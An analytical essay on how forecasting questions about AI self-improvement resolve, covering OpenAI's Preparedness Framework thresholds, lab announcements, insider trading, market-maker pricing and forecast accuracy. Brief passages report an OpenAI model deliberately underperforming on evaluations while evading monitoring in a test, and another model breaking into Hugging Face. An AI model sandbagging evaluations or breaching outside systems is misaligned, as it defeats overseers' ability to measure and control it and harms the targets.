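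Traders can ask the judge how a hypothetical case would resolve, as Nabeshima did. But the answer is public, so a trader who has correctly guessed the judge's view can make more by not asking. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one trader makes an initial bet on both the question and the chance of having read the rules correctly, and accepts the loss when wrong. This is sensible for the trader, but it leaves the rules unclear for everybody else. A Manifold engineer who replied to the finance worker's post agreed that subjective resolution suits bets among friends but is bad for questions with a larger audience.

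A judge may also stop answering. In April 2025, a trader asked in the GPT-5 market whether OpenAI's o3 model already counted as capable of recursive self-improvement, and a copy of the Manifold page from that month shows no reply. Even a question that needs no judgment can go unresolved for months. Another Manifold market, *Will GPT-5 make Manifold think very near-term AGI is more likely?*, compares the price of a separate market before GPT-5's release with its price a month later. Anyone could have read the answer off a chart in September 2025, but the market was still open eight months later, at 11%.

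## Questions that wait for a laboratory's announcement

A question writer can avoid judging an AI's abilities by resolving the question on an announcement from the company that built it. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the ...* (2025) resolves to the two dates on which OpenAI first reports a system at "High" and at "Critical" on AI self-improvement. These are capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that a laboratory defines in its own safety framework and itself declares reached or not. Forecasters then have to predict what OpenAI will publish instead of how someone will interpret the word "explosion". OpenAI writes the definitions, runs the tests and chooses when to release the results.

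### High and Critical

Both levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the April 2025 version of the document that sets out how the company handles severe risks. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)", which OpenAI defines as either of the following:

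- a superhuman research-scientist agent, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator
- a "generational model improvement", such as the step from its o1 model to o3, that the model brings about in one fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024, and keeps up for several months. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and gives four weeks as an example.

OpenAI's definition of High includes no number. A good engineer might double the output of a researcher who spends half the day fixing code, but barely help one who is waiting for chips. OpenAI has to average over such cases, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

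The lagging indicator for Critical is more exact. It requires a new generation of models in four weeks instead of twenty, a fivefold speed-up. Three months at that pace would produce about three generations, which would have taken well over a year in 2024. The pace doesn't have to keep rising, though, so a Critical report wouldn't show that an intelligence explosion had begun. The fixed 2024 baseline also makes the test easier to meet over time. If more chips and staff alone had doubled the pace by 2028, AI would need to supply only another factor of 2.5, unless OpenAI separated the two causes.

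Neither indicator quite matches the phrase it is meant to define. If an AI did all of OpenAI's research by itself at the 2024 pace, AI R&D would be fully automated without any speed-up, but this would count only if OpenAI called the AI superhuman. A superhuman agent held up by a shortage of chips would count even if models improved no faster than before.

### The forecast dates

On 1 October 2025 the community prediction on Metaculus, with 42 forecasters, was 7 April 2029 for High and October 2032 for Critical. By 17 November, with 45 forecasters, High had moved almost four months earlier, to 16 December 2028, and Critical thirteen months earlier, to September 2031. These forecasts are now more than a year old and predate every model released in 2026.

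Manifold has a copy of the High question, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI Self-improvement?*, which the user Bayesian posted with a link to the Metaculus original. On 13 September 2025 its price was 46% for "Before H1 2028" and 59% for "Before H2 2028". Taken literally, those options end on 1 January and 1 July 2028, which puts the median near the end of February 2028, more than a year earlier than the date Metaculus forecast two and a half weeks later. But some traders may have read "before H1" as before the *end* of that half-year. That reading moves the median to late August and could explain a large part of the gap between the two sites.

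### What OpenAI has declared

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on what was then its most capable broadly released model, states: "In AI Self-Improvement, Astra does not reach our High threshold." OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026 and last amended it on 29 September, so it settles the position up to then but not for models released afterwards. The Critical threshold looks further away. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described full recursive self-improvement in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a state to avoid, and he probably would not have done so if the company had already reported reaching it.

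The same card rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It seems strange that such a model would help each OpenAI researcher less than a mid-career engineer would. One explanation is that High depends on the model's effect on a whole research staff, which may lag its abilities by months. Another is that OpenAI requires more for High than the wording suggests.

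The tests don't settle which explanation is right. One of them, MLE-Bench Revised, has 72 machine-learning problems. An agent may submit up to three attempts to a leaderboard as it works, and its score is its percentile rank among strong solutions. This measures skill at problems somebody else has set up, and converting the score into an equivalent number of engineers requires further judgment. Under the framework, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the final decision reflects "holistic judgment".

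The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. Senior management can accept or reject it, with oversight from a committee of the board. Forecasters who wanted to avoid a judge with a stake in the answer therefore now rely on one whose stake is much larger.

### The question that resolved in twelve weeks

Metaculus has resolved one question of this type, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st ...* (2024), which opened on 4 December 2024. It would resolve Yes if, by the end of 2025, OpenAI reported a score of Medium or higher, before any safeguards, on "Model Autonomy", the predecessor of its AI self-improvement category. A copy of the question from 23 February 2025 shows that it had already resolved Yes.

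The resolution was most likely based on OpenAI's o3-mini. According to the Manifold market's background text, o3-mini and deep research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, scored Medium. o1 can't have been the reason, because it scored only Low, as did GPT-4o. OpenAI launched o3-mini and deep research around the start of February 2025, and o3-mini came first.

A model could reach Medium in two ways. It could reliably carry out varied chains of actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server or completing a paid job on the freelance site Fiverr. Or it could do well-specified coding tasks in a toy repository with the help of some basic software. The second is far easier. A forecaster who considered only the first, and thought it unlikely within a year, could have been right about that and still answered the question wrongly. Critical on self-improvement also has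 an either/or definition, so forecasters should start with whichever alternative a laboratory could more easily declare met.

The community prediction ended at 99.9%, but its Baseline score was only 7.9, partly because the question resolved early. The question was open for at most 81 of its 392 scheduled days, so even a forecaster who was certain from the first day could have earned no more than about 21 points.

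### When the company replaces the document

In April 2025 OpenAI abolished its Model Autonomy category. It made self-improvement a separate category, moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research topics, and dropped the "low" and "medium" levels. If no model had reached Medium by then, the question would have had more than eight months left to run, but OpenAI could no longer have reported that a model had reached it. A strict resolver would have resolved the question No at the end of the year, and a more cautious one would have annulled it.

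The rewrite also removed the lower levels that forecasters could have used as early signs. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary from the time, regretted the loss of the clear chart of levels. Under the current version, OpenAI has nothing to declare on self-improvement until a model reaches High.

OpenAI plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework again. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company wrote "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework" and said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported two causes: Astra's cyber abilities, and an unreleased OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI gave no date for the change and no new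 levels.

OpenAI appears not to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), of 18 November, describes new "safety cases" and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. These could become the core of a new framework, but it is unclear whether it would keep the High and Critical levels. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach while introducing a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal duties in California and the EU. The announcement lists loss of control, but not self-improvement, among the risks that the second document covers, so forecasters may not be able to use it as a substitute.

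In the April 2025 text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra then reached Critical in cybersecurity under the old text, so even a stated plan to update isn't a reliable guide to when the update will happen.

If OpenAI's replacement keeps the name "High" but changes its meaning, a Metaculus resolver who goes by the name will apply a test that most forecasters never saw. If OpenAI renames the level, someone will have to decide whether the new one is equivalent. If OpenAI drops the level, it might never make the report, and the Metaculus question could stay open until its scheduled resolution in March 2041.

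This risk should affect the price even among traders who agree about AI. Suppose a trader sees a 50% chance that OpenAI reports High by the end of 2028 if the framework stays as it is, and a 60% chance that OpenAI replaces it first. After a replacement, the trader thinks the market is equally likely to carry on as before, resolve NO or resolve N/A. The chance of YES is then 30% and the chance of N/A is 20%. Since N/A returns the stakes, the fair price is 30/80, or about 38%, which is 12 points lower than if the framework were certain to stay as it is.

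A question could include a fallback:

> If OpenAI replaces the framework, the definitions of April 2025 continue to apply. The question then resolves YES if OpenAI, or an outside evaluator with access to its research, states that a model meets the old definition. If neither has done so by the deadline, it resolves NO.

This protects forecasters from a change of label. It would probably lower the chance of YES, because OpenAI would have little reason to comment on a definition it had abandoned.

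### What the laboratories said in 2026

Laboratories also make statements outside their frameworks, which can easily be mistaken for declarations. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That month it also published a card that rated Astra below High. The two are compatible, since an intern is less useful than a mid-career engineer, but a trader who saw only the intern headline might have bought YES on High and lost.

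OpenAI wrote in September, in a post quoted by Business Today, that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". Pachocki said in November that OpenAI's most recent models had benefited from "meaningful design contributions coming from AI". Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. It also said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

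Here is how each statement would bear on four typical wordings, for the company that made it.

| Statement | AI contributes to building better AI | AI does at least half of the research | Progress is five times as fast as in 2024 | No human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a research intern | YES | Not shown | Not shown | NO |
| AI contributed to the design of OpenAI's newest models | YES | Not shown | Not shown | NO |
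| Fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | NO |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research | YES | NO, if "does" means "leads" | Not shown | NO |
| Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration | Not addressed | Not addressed | NO, if the baselines are similar | Not addressed |

Only the loosest wording resolves YES. The Metaculus question is narrower than any of the four because both of its dates depend on OpenAI. Nothing Anthropic says can resolve it, even if Anthropic fully automates its research.

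Anthropic's two findings are more consistent than they may seem. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking up any human time and gave no help with the rest, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work, well short of twice as much. In practice, Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, which raises the gain, and people spend time supervising the work it does lead, which lowers it.

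### Reasons to announce early

A company can declare a level before it is sure. The Astra card describes the model in one place as reaching High on biological and chemical risk, and in another as "precautionarily treated as High". Astra scored above the threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests, but on one of the three only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. On that test, which covers tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% before the adjustment and 90% after it, against a threshold of 80%. OpenAI says laboratory studies may still change its conclusion.

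The adjustment makes sense for safety, since a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, but it is awkward for a forecasting question. If OpenAI treats some future model as High on self-improvement as a precaution, a lenient resolver will accept this as a report that the model "achieved" High, and the question will stay resolved YES even if OpenAI later reverses the classification.

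The cyber case shows how much the wording can matter. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not yet classified the model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* did so on 1 September. A market on whether OpenAI would report Critical "in August" could have resolved yes or no, depending on whether the 7 August statement counted as a report.

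OpenAI would lose fairly little by declaring High on self-improvement. The framework requires only that security controls meet its High standard, and Astra's cyber level already requires more. OpenAI may even benefit, as investors could see an AI that speeds up AI research as a reason to invest more, and cautious customers and regulators could credit the company for its candour.

### Reasons to announce late or never

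The Critical threshold is different because the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out what those safeguards would be. A Critical ruling could stop the company's main work, so its managers have a strong reason to conclude that a borderline model falls short of the threshold.

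Astra's release suggests a way around this. OpenAI spent August tightening its safeguards and pausing work that didn't meet them, confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, and began to release the model two days later. If a company gets its safeguards ready before it confirms the level, confirming is much less of a burden. But the date of the report then depends as much on when the safeguards were ready as on when the model reached the level, so a question that resolves on that date will resolve late too.

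A company can also announce a milestone late by mistake, because it underestimates its own model. Constantin reports that, according to Pachocki, OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do. OpenAI's tests may understate research ability too. The framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, and OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught. The setting was artificial, and there is no evidence that Astra hid any research ability.

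A laboratory might never report on some of its models. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" and may redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. A laboratory might well keep its best AI researcher for itself, since selling it would give competitors the same advantage. The framework requires OpenAI to test important agents that it uses only internally, but testing them doesn't oblige the company to publish the results.

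The post that Business Today quotes says OpenAI should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must also depend on informed democratic choices. This pledge should lower forecasts on any question that requires such self-improvement to happen, including questions about an AI building its successor with no human involvement, which Clark expects by 2028. It has less effect on the Metaculus question, because a superhuman research agent would qualify as Critical even if nobody let it run the laboratory.

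The pledge also gives OpenAI a reason to keep one person involved in its research and to describe that research as not fully autonomous. The description would be true even if a manager only glanced at the AI's plan before approving each training run.

### Employees who know first

Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI's evaluators presumably knew more about Astra's cyber level than outside traders did. An employee who knew the company was about to confirm the level could have bought YES shares at, say, Ṁ0.60 and collected Ṁ1 each within weeks. Members of the Safety Advisory Group would have an even greater advantage, because they help make the decision.

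It would be hard to object in principle to an employee who knows the answer betting on Manifold. The site lets a question's own judge bet on it, as Helm-Burger did, and a judge has more power than someone who only knows the answer. On Metaculus, an insider could gain points and perhaps prize money.

The rules are stricter where real money is involved. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates Kalshi, and its anti-fraud rule prohibits trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to the information's owner. An OpenAI employee who used an unpublished test result to trade on Kalshi would probably break this rule. For now, the temptation is in real-money markets for predicting which laboratory will have the top model on a given date, where knowing a release date in advance is worth a lot.

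There is a case for letting insiders trade when only play money is at stake, because a forecast of whether OpenAI is about to declare High is better if some of the people who know are betting. But the other traders lose to them and may stop taking part. If only insiders remained, the price would be hard to interpret on the many days when they have no news.

### Outside auditors

An obvious remedy is for someone other than the laboratory to do the reporting. The framework provides for outside tests of a model, but only when OpenAI decides that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from autumn 2026, goes further, calling for common transparency rules for frontier laboratories and for stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

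An auditor with no stake in the company would have less reason than the company to announce early or late. If the rules covered internal models, an auditor could also report on an AI that never goes on sale. But "pre-deployment" evaluations might miss such an AI, because no deployment is planned.

Auditors wouldn't make the definition of High any clearer. To judge whether a model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would, they would need to compare what the researchers produce with the model to what they produce without it, and to a 2024 baseline that nobody can now measure. Two honest auditors could disagree. The lagging indicator of Critical would be much easier to audit, because auditors would mostly need dated records of training runs and some agreement on what counts as a "generation".

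### A shared measure

Pachocki proposes agreeing on a number instead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen, and OpenAI reports its logarithm, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main dataset and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4's to a choice among 2.5. Models that produced what Pachocki calls groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

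He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that none of them will cross until they can monitor their models well enough. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ.

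A forecasting question based on such a number, such as "Will OpenAI report a log-perplexity below 0.70 before 2028?", is short and easy to resolve on the day, but it depends on OpenAI's own report. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, notes that the values come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and that the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. If OpenAI refreshed that dataset with code its own models had written, the score might improve simply because models predict code in their own style more easily.

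For the measure to be shared, other laboratories would have to agree to use it, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no sign in November that any had. The scores would also need adjusting before they could be compared, because companies cut text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens average four characters and another's five, two models that both score 0.2 per character will score 0.8 and 1.0 per token. That difference is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring per character on a common text would fix this, provided that an outsider keeps the text secret so that no company trains on it.

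Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for *one* measure of progress, which seems right. As a measure of self-improvement, it has large gaps, some of which Pachocki lists himself. It covers only the first stage of training. Reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, and an agent that rewrites its own program, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, leaves the underlying model unchanged. An AI could get much better at improving AI in these ways without changing the agreed number. A limit on perplexity would even encourage companies to focus on these methods.

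Acceleration is also hard to see in the number. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. If the floor is 0.5, going from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 13% of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.66 removes 20%. If it is 0.6, the same two steps remove 20% and 40%. With either floor, removing the same share of the avoidable error at each step would look like a slowdown on the chart, because each drop would be smaller than the last.

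The measure also doesn't distinguish between progress by people and progress by AI. Pachocki presents this as an advantage, since a limit would apply however much of its research a company had automated. For a question about recursive self-improvement, that distinction is the main thing missing. OpenAI's perplexity fell much faster in 2026 than before, and Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. Publishing the curve lets other people see the acceleration, but they still have to rely on OpenAI's explanation of the cause.

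## How a few traders set the price

All of these questions show a price, even those that have had almost no trades. This is because an automated market maker, a program with a pool of YES and NO shares, will trade with anyone at any time.

Manifold's *Maniswap* describes the simplest version. The program turns each mana that a trader pays into one YES share and one NO share, which together always pay Ṁ1. It adds both shares to the pool, then gives the trader shares of the kind they want until the number of YES shares in the pool multiplied by the number of NO shares is the same as before the trade. The price of YES is the number of NO shares in the pool divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

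Suppose the pool has 100 YES and 100 NO shares, so the product is 10,000 and the price is 50%. Someone bets Ṁ50 on YES, and the pool grows to 150 of each. To bring the product back to 10,000, the program keeps 66.7 YES shares and gives the trader the other 83.3, at an average of Ṁ0.60 each. The price is now 150/216.7, or 69%.

A second trader who still thinks the probability is 50% can undo this by betting Ṁ33 on NO, which buys 83.3 NO shares. If 50% is right, those shares are worth about Ṁ42 on average, so the expected profit for correcting a 19-point error is about Ṁ8, which may not be paid until 2035. Even someone who knew the answer could win at most Ṁ100 from the original pool. A new user who bet their entire starting Ṁ1,000 on YES would push the price from 50% to 99% and win about Ṁ91 if the answer was YES.

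The price is harder to move in a larger pool. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, the site adds liquidity (the capital in the pool) as more people trade, and anyone can contribute more. In February 2026 the software explosion question had Ṁ100 of liquidity and the GPT-5 market had about Ṁ2,200. Under the simple rule, raising the first from 66% to 76% would cost about Ṁ39, and raising the second from 16% to 26% would cost about Ṁ340.

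Manifold's *Market details*, an older guide, describes a refinement that keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two totals constant, with weights based on the creator's chosen starting probability. A question can then open at 20% with 100 shares of each kind, though a Ṁ50 bet on YES would still take it to 65%. The two rules are identical for a question that opens at 50%.

A sudden price jump in a small market can be right. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how bets of about Ṁ300, then worth $3, caused spikes in a market with very little liquidity. Other traders kept pushing the price back down because they didn't assume the buyer had inside information. The statement did appear, so the spikes were more accurate than the corrections.

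### The prices and what is behind them

Manifold's *Hardware Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* requires effective compute per dollar or per joule to rise 100-fold within five years, mainly because of hardware. It also requires a loop in which AI speeds up chip design or production. Manifold's *5-Year Superexponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* is the closest to a direct test of acceleration of the questions compared here. It requires at least five years in which doubling times shrink fairly smoothly, so that a constant growth rate fitted to the early years would underpredict growth in the later ones.

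| Question | Deadline | Price | Traders | Volume | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Before 2035 | 59% | 12 | Ṁ560 | 9 January 2025 |
| Intelligence explosion | Before 2035 | 78% | 15 | Ṁ685 | 30 October 2025 |
| Software explosion | Before 2040 | 66% | 7 | Ṁ187 | 7 February 2026 |
| Hardware explosion | Before 2040 | 27% | 2 | Ṁ66 | 7 February 2026 |
| Five-year superexponential explosion | Before 2040 | 48% | 1 | Ṁ5 | 15 December 2025 |
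| Three self-improvement cycles | Before December 2029; before December 2035 | 50%; 89% | 2 | Ṁ189 | 25 March 2026 |
| AI better than the average AI researcher | Before 2030; 2035; 2040 | 60%; 69%; 84% | 44 | Ṁ3,800 | 25 March 2026 |
| OpenAI reports High on self-improvement | Before H1 2028; before H2 2030 | 46%; 72% | 3 | Ṁ870 | 13 December 2025 |
| GPT-5 capable of recursive self-improvement | Closes in 2026 | 16% | 190 | Ṁ80,000 | 7 February 2026 |

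A question's volume is the total mana traded on it. On the latest figures, the four explosion questions have a combined volume of Ṁ943, which is less than Manifold gives a new user.

Some of these prices look like the result of one or two bets. If the superexponential question opened at 50% with 100 YES and 100 NO shares, a single bet of Ṁ5 on NO would move it to 47.6%, which rounds to 48%. From the same start, a bet of Ṁ66 on NO would move the hardware question to 26.6%, which rounds to 27%. Each bet equals the question's entire trading volume.

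The main explosion question's rise from 59% to 78% took little more money. In a pool of the same size, a single bet of Ṁ68 would have been enough, and trading between the two dates totalled Ṁ125. Earlier, FrisbeeFilosophy had bought Ṁ100 of YES, 18% of all trading up to January 2025, while complaining that the criteria left out AI with humans in the loop. When MalachiteEagle, the question's author, pointed to the relevant bullet point, FrisbeeFilosophy replied, "guess I read too quickly".

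A market with high volume can still have an out-of-date price. The GPT-5 market had reached Ṁ78,000 in volume and 178 traders by 30 November 2024. Over the next fourteen months, which included the release of GPT-5, it gained only 12 traders and about Ṁ2,000 in volume, so its steady price may reflect a lack of interest as much as a settled view. In the market on OpenAI's High level, the prices for the first and second halves of 2028 did not change between September and December 2025, although Metaculus' forecast date for the same event became almost four months earlier during the autumn.

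### Do the prices contradict each other?

An event can't be more likely than something it requires. An explosion that meets MalachiteEagle's criteria would almost certainly involve an AI that is better at AI research than the average researcher. Yet traders put the chance of the explosion at 78% on 30 October 2025 and the chance of such an AI at 76% on 24 November, both by 2035. The price for the AI had fallen to 69% by March 2026, though the price for the explosion may have fallen too.

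The prices contradict each other by only two points, but the price for the explosion should be well below the other, because an explosion also requires accelerating returns and profound effects on society. Taken literally, the prices mean that an AI better than human researchers would be certain to cause an explosion in time.

A trader could have tried to profit from this by buying a NO share on the explosion for about Ṁ0.22 and a YES share on the better researcher for about Ṁ0.76. If both resolvers judge correctly, the pair pays at least Ṁ1, and it pays Ṁ2 if AI overtakes researchers without an explosion. If that outcome has a 20% chance, the expected payout is Ṁ1.20, for a cost of Ṁ0.98. But the pools are small, the mana could stay locked up until 2035, and the two resolvers might apply different standards. The trader would lose both bets if a lenient resolver counted synthetic training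 data as an explosion and a strict one ruled that no AI brainstormed with coworkers well enough to qualify.

The software question has a lower probability than the main explosion question despite its later deadline, which can be consistent because it excludes explosions driven mainly by hardware. If every explosion before 2035 would satisfy either the software question or the hardware one by 2040, the chance of at least one of those two must be at least 78%. Their prices add up to 93%, so they meet this condition if the chance of both is no more than 15% (both could happen, in different five-year periods). If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 18% and the chance of at least one would be 75%, which is three points too low. The two questions have at most nine traders between them, so a gap that small isn't meaningful.

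Other pairs of questions can't be compared this way. An explosion that was over in two years would count for MalachiteEagle's question but not for the superexponential one, so 78% on the first is compatible with 48% on the second. The three-cycle question is at 89% by late 2035, far above the better-researcher question, but three gains of 5% don't require an AI that is as good as a researcher.

Prices for different deadlines within one question are easier to check. The three-cycle question is priced at 50% for before December 2029 and also at 50% for before December 2030. These prices imply no chance of it happening in the year between, but an 11% chance in the year after that. The two traders probably didn't adjust the December 2030 price.

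On the better-researcher question, the price for "before 2030" fell from 72% to 60% between November and March, and "before 2035" fell from 76% to 69%, but every later date stayed the same. Someone probably sold the first two options and ignored the rest, since the question gained only two traders and roughly Ṁ250 in volume over those four months, though traders may have come to expect a delay until the late 2030s.

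### How accurate are such prices?

Studies of accuracy usually use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where YES counts as 1 and NO as 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Manifold's *7. Major progress will be made on building AI systems*, the market that Toews judged, was priced at 74% with 20 traders in September 2025. His verdict meant YES, so that price scores 0.26², or about 0.07. One good score is weak evidence of accuracy, so researchers average scores over many questions.

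*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compared 64 yes-or-no questions that appeared on both sites. The mean score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold (lower is better), a statistically significant difference, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. The questions were not a random sample. Metaculus also had many more forecasters on average, so the result could reflect the size of the crowd more than the method.

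*Manifold Markets isn't very good* cites the sites' own figures of 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold, which come from partly different questions. It also reports a systematic bias towards YES on Manifold. That would matter here, because YES is the exciting answer to most questions about self-improvement and little money is bet on NO.

More forecasters seem to improve accuracy on Metaculus. Across 626 yes-or-no questions with a horizon of less than a year, the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life scored an average of 0.196 with two to seven forecasters, 0.174 with 23 to 31, and 0.150 with 128 to 181 (lower is better). But the smallest group had only 11 questions, and the estimated gain from doubling the number of forecasters was 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Questions that attract more forecasters may also be easier.

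Drawing random groups of different sizes from the forecasters on the same question avoids that last problem. Larger groups still did better on average, and their scores became much more consistent as group size increased to about 30 people. But larger groups are more likely to include recent forecasts, which tend to be better, so this method probably overstates the benefit of group size.

These numbers don't transfer neatly to Manifold, where one of 15 traders can outweigh all the others by betting more.

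The real-money study in Asterisk covered 5,703 resolved markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that its author considered potentially useful. He compared prices with outcomes 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Higher volume went with better accuracy among markets that lasted at least 90 days, which made up about a quarter of the sample. He suspects that some high-volume markets have only a few traders betting thousands of dollars each, which would weaken any advantage from having a crowd.

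His clearest example of a thin market going wrong is from Kalshi in 2021. Its weekly Covid markets averaged $8,000 in volume, which he considers too low to be credible. One of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved YES.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns long-term questions. The sample of 626 left out horizons longer than a year because Metaculus had been poorly calibrated on them, meaning that its probabilities did not match how often events happened. Kalshi opened in 2021 and Manifold around the end of that year, so no ten-year question on either site has run its full term. Those that have already resolved are a biased sample, because a question such as "before 2035" can resolve early only as YES.

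It would take about 20 independent outcomes to distinguish questions that truly have a 78% chance from questions with a 60% chance. Even a long record might not provide them, because the intelligence explosion questions aren't independent. A single breakthrough could resolve most of them as YES, and a long stagnation would resolve most of them as NO.

### What a columnist can take from them

In July 2026 the economic commentator James Pethokoukis published *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*. Its subtitle suggested that prediction markets "could be hinting at just such a possibility". Pethokoukis favours faster AI progress. He had doubted that governments would do much to delay it, partly because of the history of attempts to regulate social media, polarisation in Washington and competition with China.

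Prices on self-improvement itself can't support the headline, because they give the probability of a technical development, not how frightened people are or what governments will do about it. A falling price is also ambiguous. When the better-researcher question fell from 72% to 60%, traders may have come to expect a slowdown, or they may have become less optimistic about the science. There was so little trading that one person could have caused the drop.

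A market on policy would be more relevant. Manifold's market on whether there will be "a major self-improving AI policy" before 2028 stood at 74% in March 2026. That doesn't necessarily support Pethokoukis, because a major policy could be a reporting requirement that doesn't slow anyone down, or even a subsidy.

To test his claim, a site could run two markets on the same binding limit on AI training. One would count only if a laboratory first reports a large self-improvement milestone, and the other only if none does. Prices of 40% and 15% would suggest that traders expect the milestone to make a limit more likely. They wouldn't prove that fear was the reason, because such milestones might often come with accidents that would lead to regulation anyway. Both markets would also miss slowdowns that companies impose on themselves, like OpenAI's pause in some of its work on Astra the month after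 the column.

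## Payouts in a world transformed by AI

The calculations so far assume that a mana won on YES is worth the same as a mana won on NO. That is reasonable for an election, but YES shares on an intelligence explosion pay out in a world that the explosion has changed. People might be very rich, out of work or dead, and Manifold might not exist.

The payout weight of an outcome is the value to the trader of a unit of winnings in that outcome, multiplied by the chance that the winnings are paid. Suppose winnings from a NO bet are certain to be paid and would be as useful as money is today, so the weight of NO is 1. If winnings from a YES bet would be only half as useful and had a 40% chance of being paid, the weight of YES would be 0.2.

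Let p be the trader's belief that the question will resolve YES, q the price of a YES share, and w the YES weight divided by the NO weight. One mana buys 1/q YES shares, with an expected value of pw/q, or 1/(1 − q) NO shares, with an expected value of (1 − p)/(1 − q). The trader is indifferent between the two sides when these are equal:

q = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

With a belief of 30% and w = 0.2, that price is 8%. If the market price is 15%, this trader buys NO, despite thinking that YES is twice as likely as the market price implies. Solving for the belief gives p = q / (q + w(1 − q)), so if every trader had these weights, a price of 30% would reflect a belief of 68%.

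The odds implied by the price equal the odds implied by the belief multiplied by w. The last column of the table below applies this to the main explosion question, which stood at 78% in October 2025.

| YES payout relative to NO (w) | Break-even price for a belief of 30% | Belief behind a price of 78% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | None |
| 0.2 | 8% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 88% |
| 1 | 30% | 78% |
| 2 | 46% | 64% |
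| 5 | 68% | 41% |

### What winnings would be worth

If an intelligence explosion kills everyone, the weight w is 0, so the break-even price is 0% whether the trader puts the chance at 1% or 90%. Abundance reduces w less. An extra $1,000 means less to someone who is already rich, and if its value is inversely proportional to wealth, w is 0.1 in a world where the trader is ten times as rich.

Money could also matter more after an intelligence explosion. In the model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people's wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much AI labour they control afterwards. A programmer who expects to lose their job has a simpler reason to value YES winnings highly, because the money would arrive when their salary stops. With w = 2, this programmer would pay up to 46% of the payout for a YES contract on an event they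 consider 30% likely, much as people pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss.

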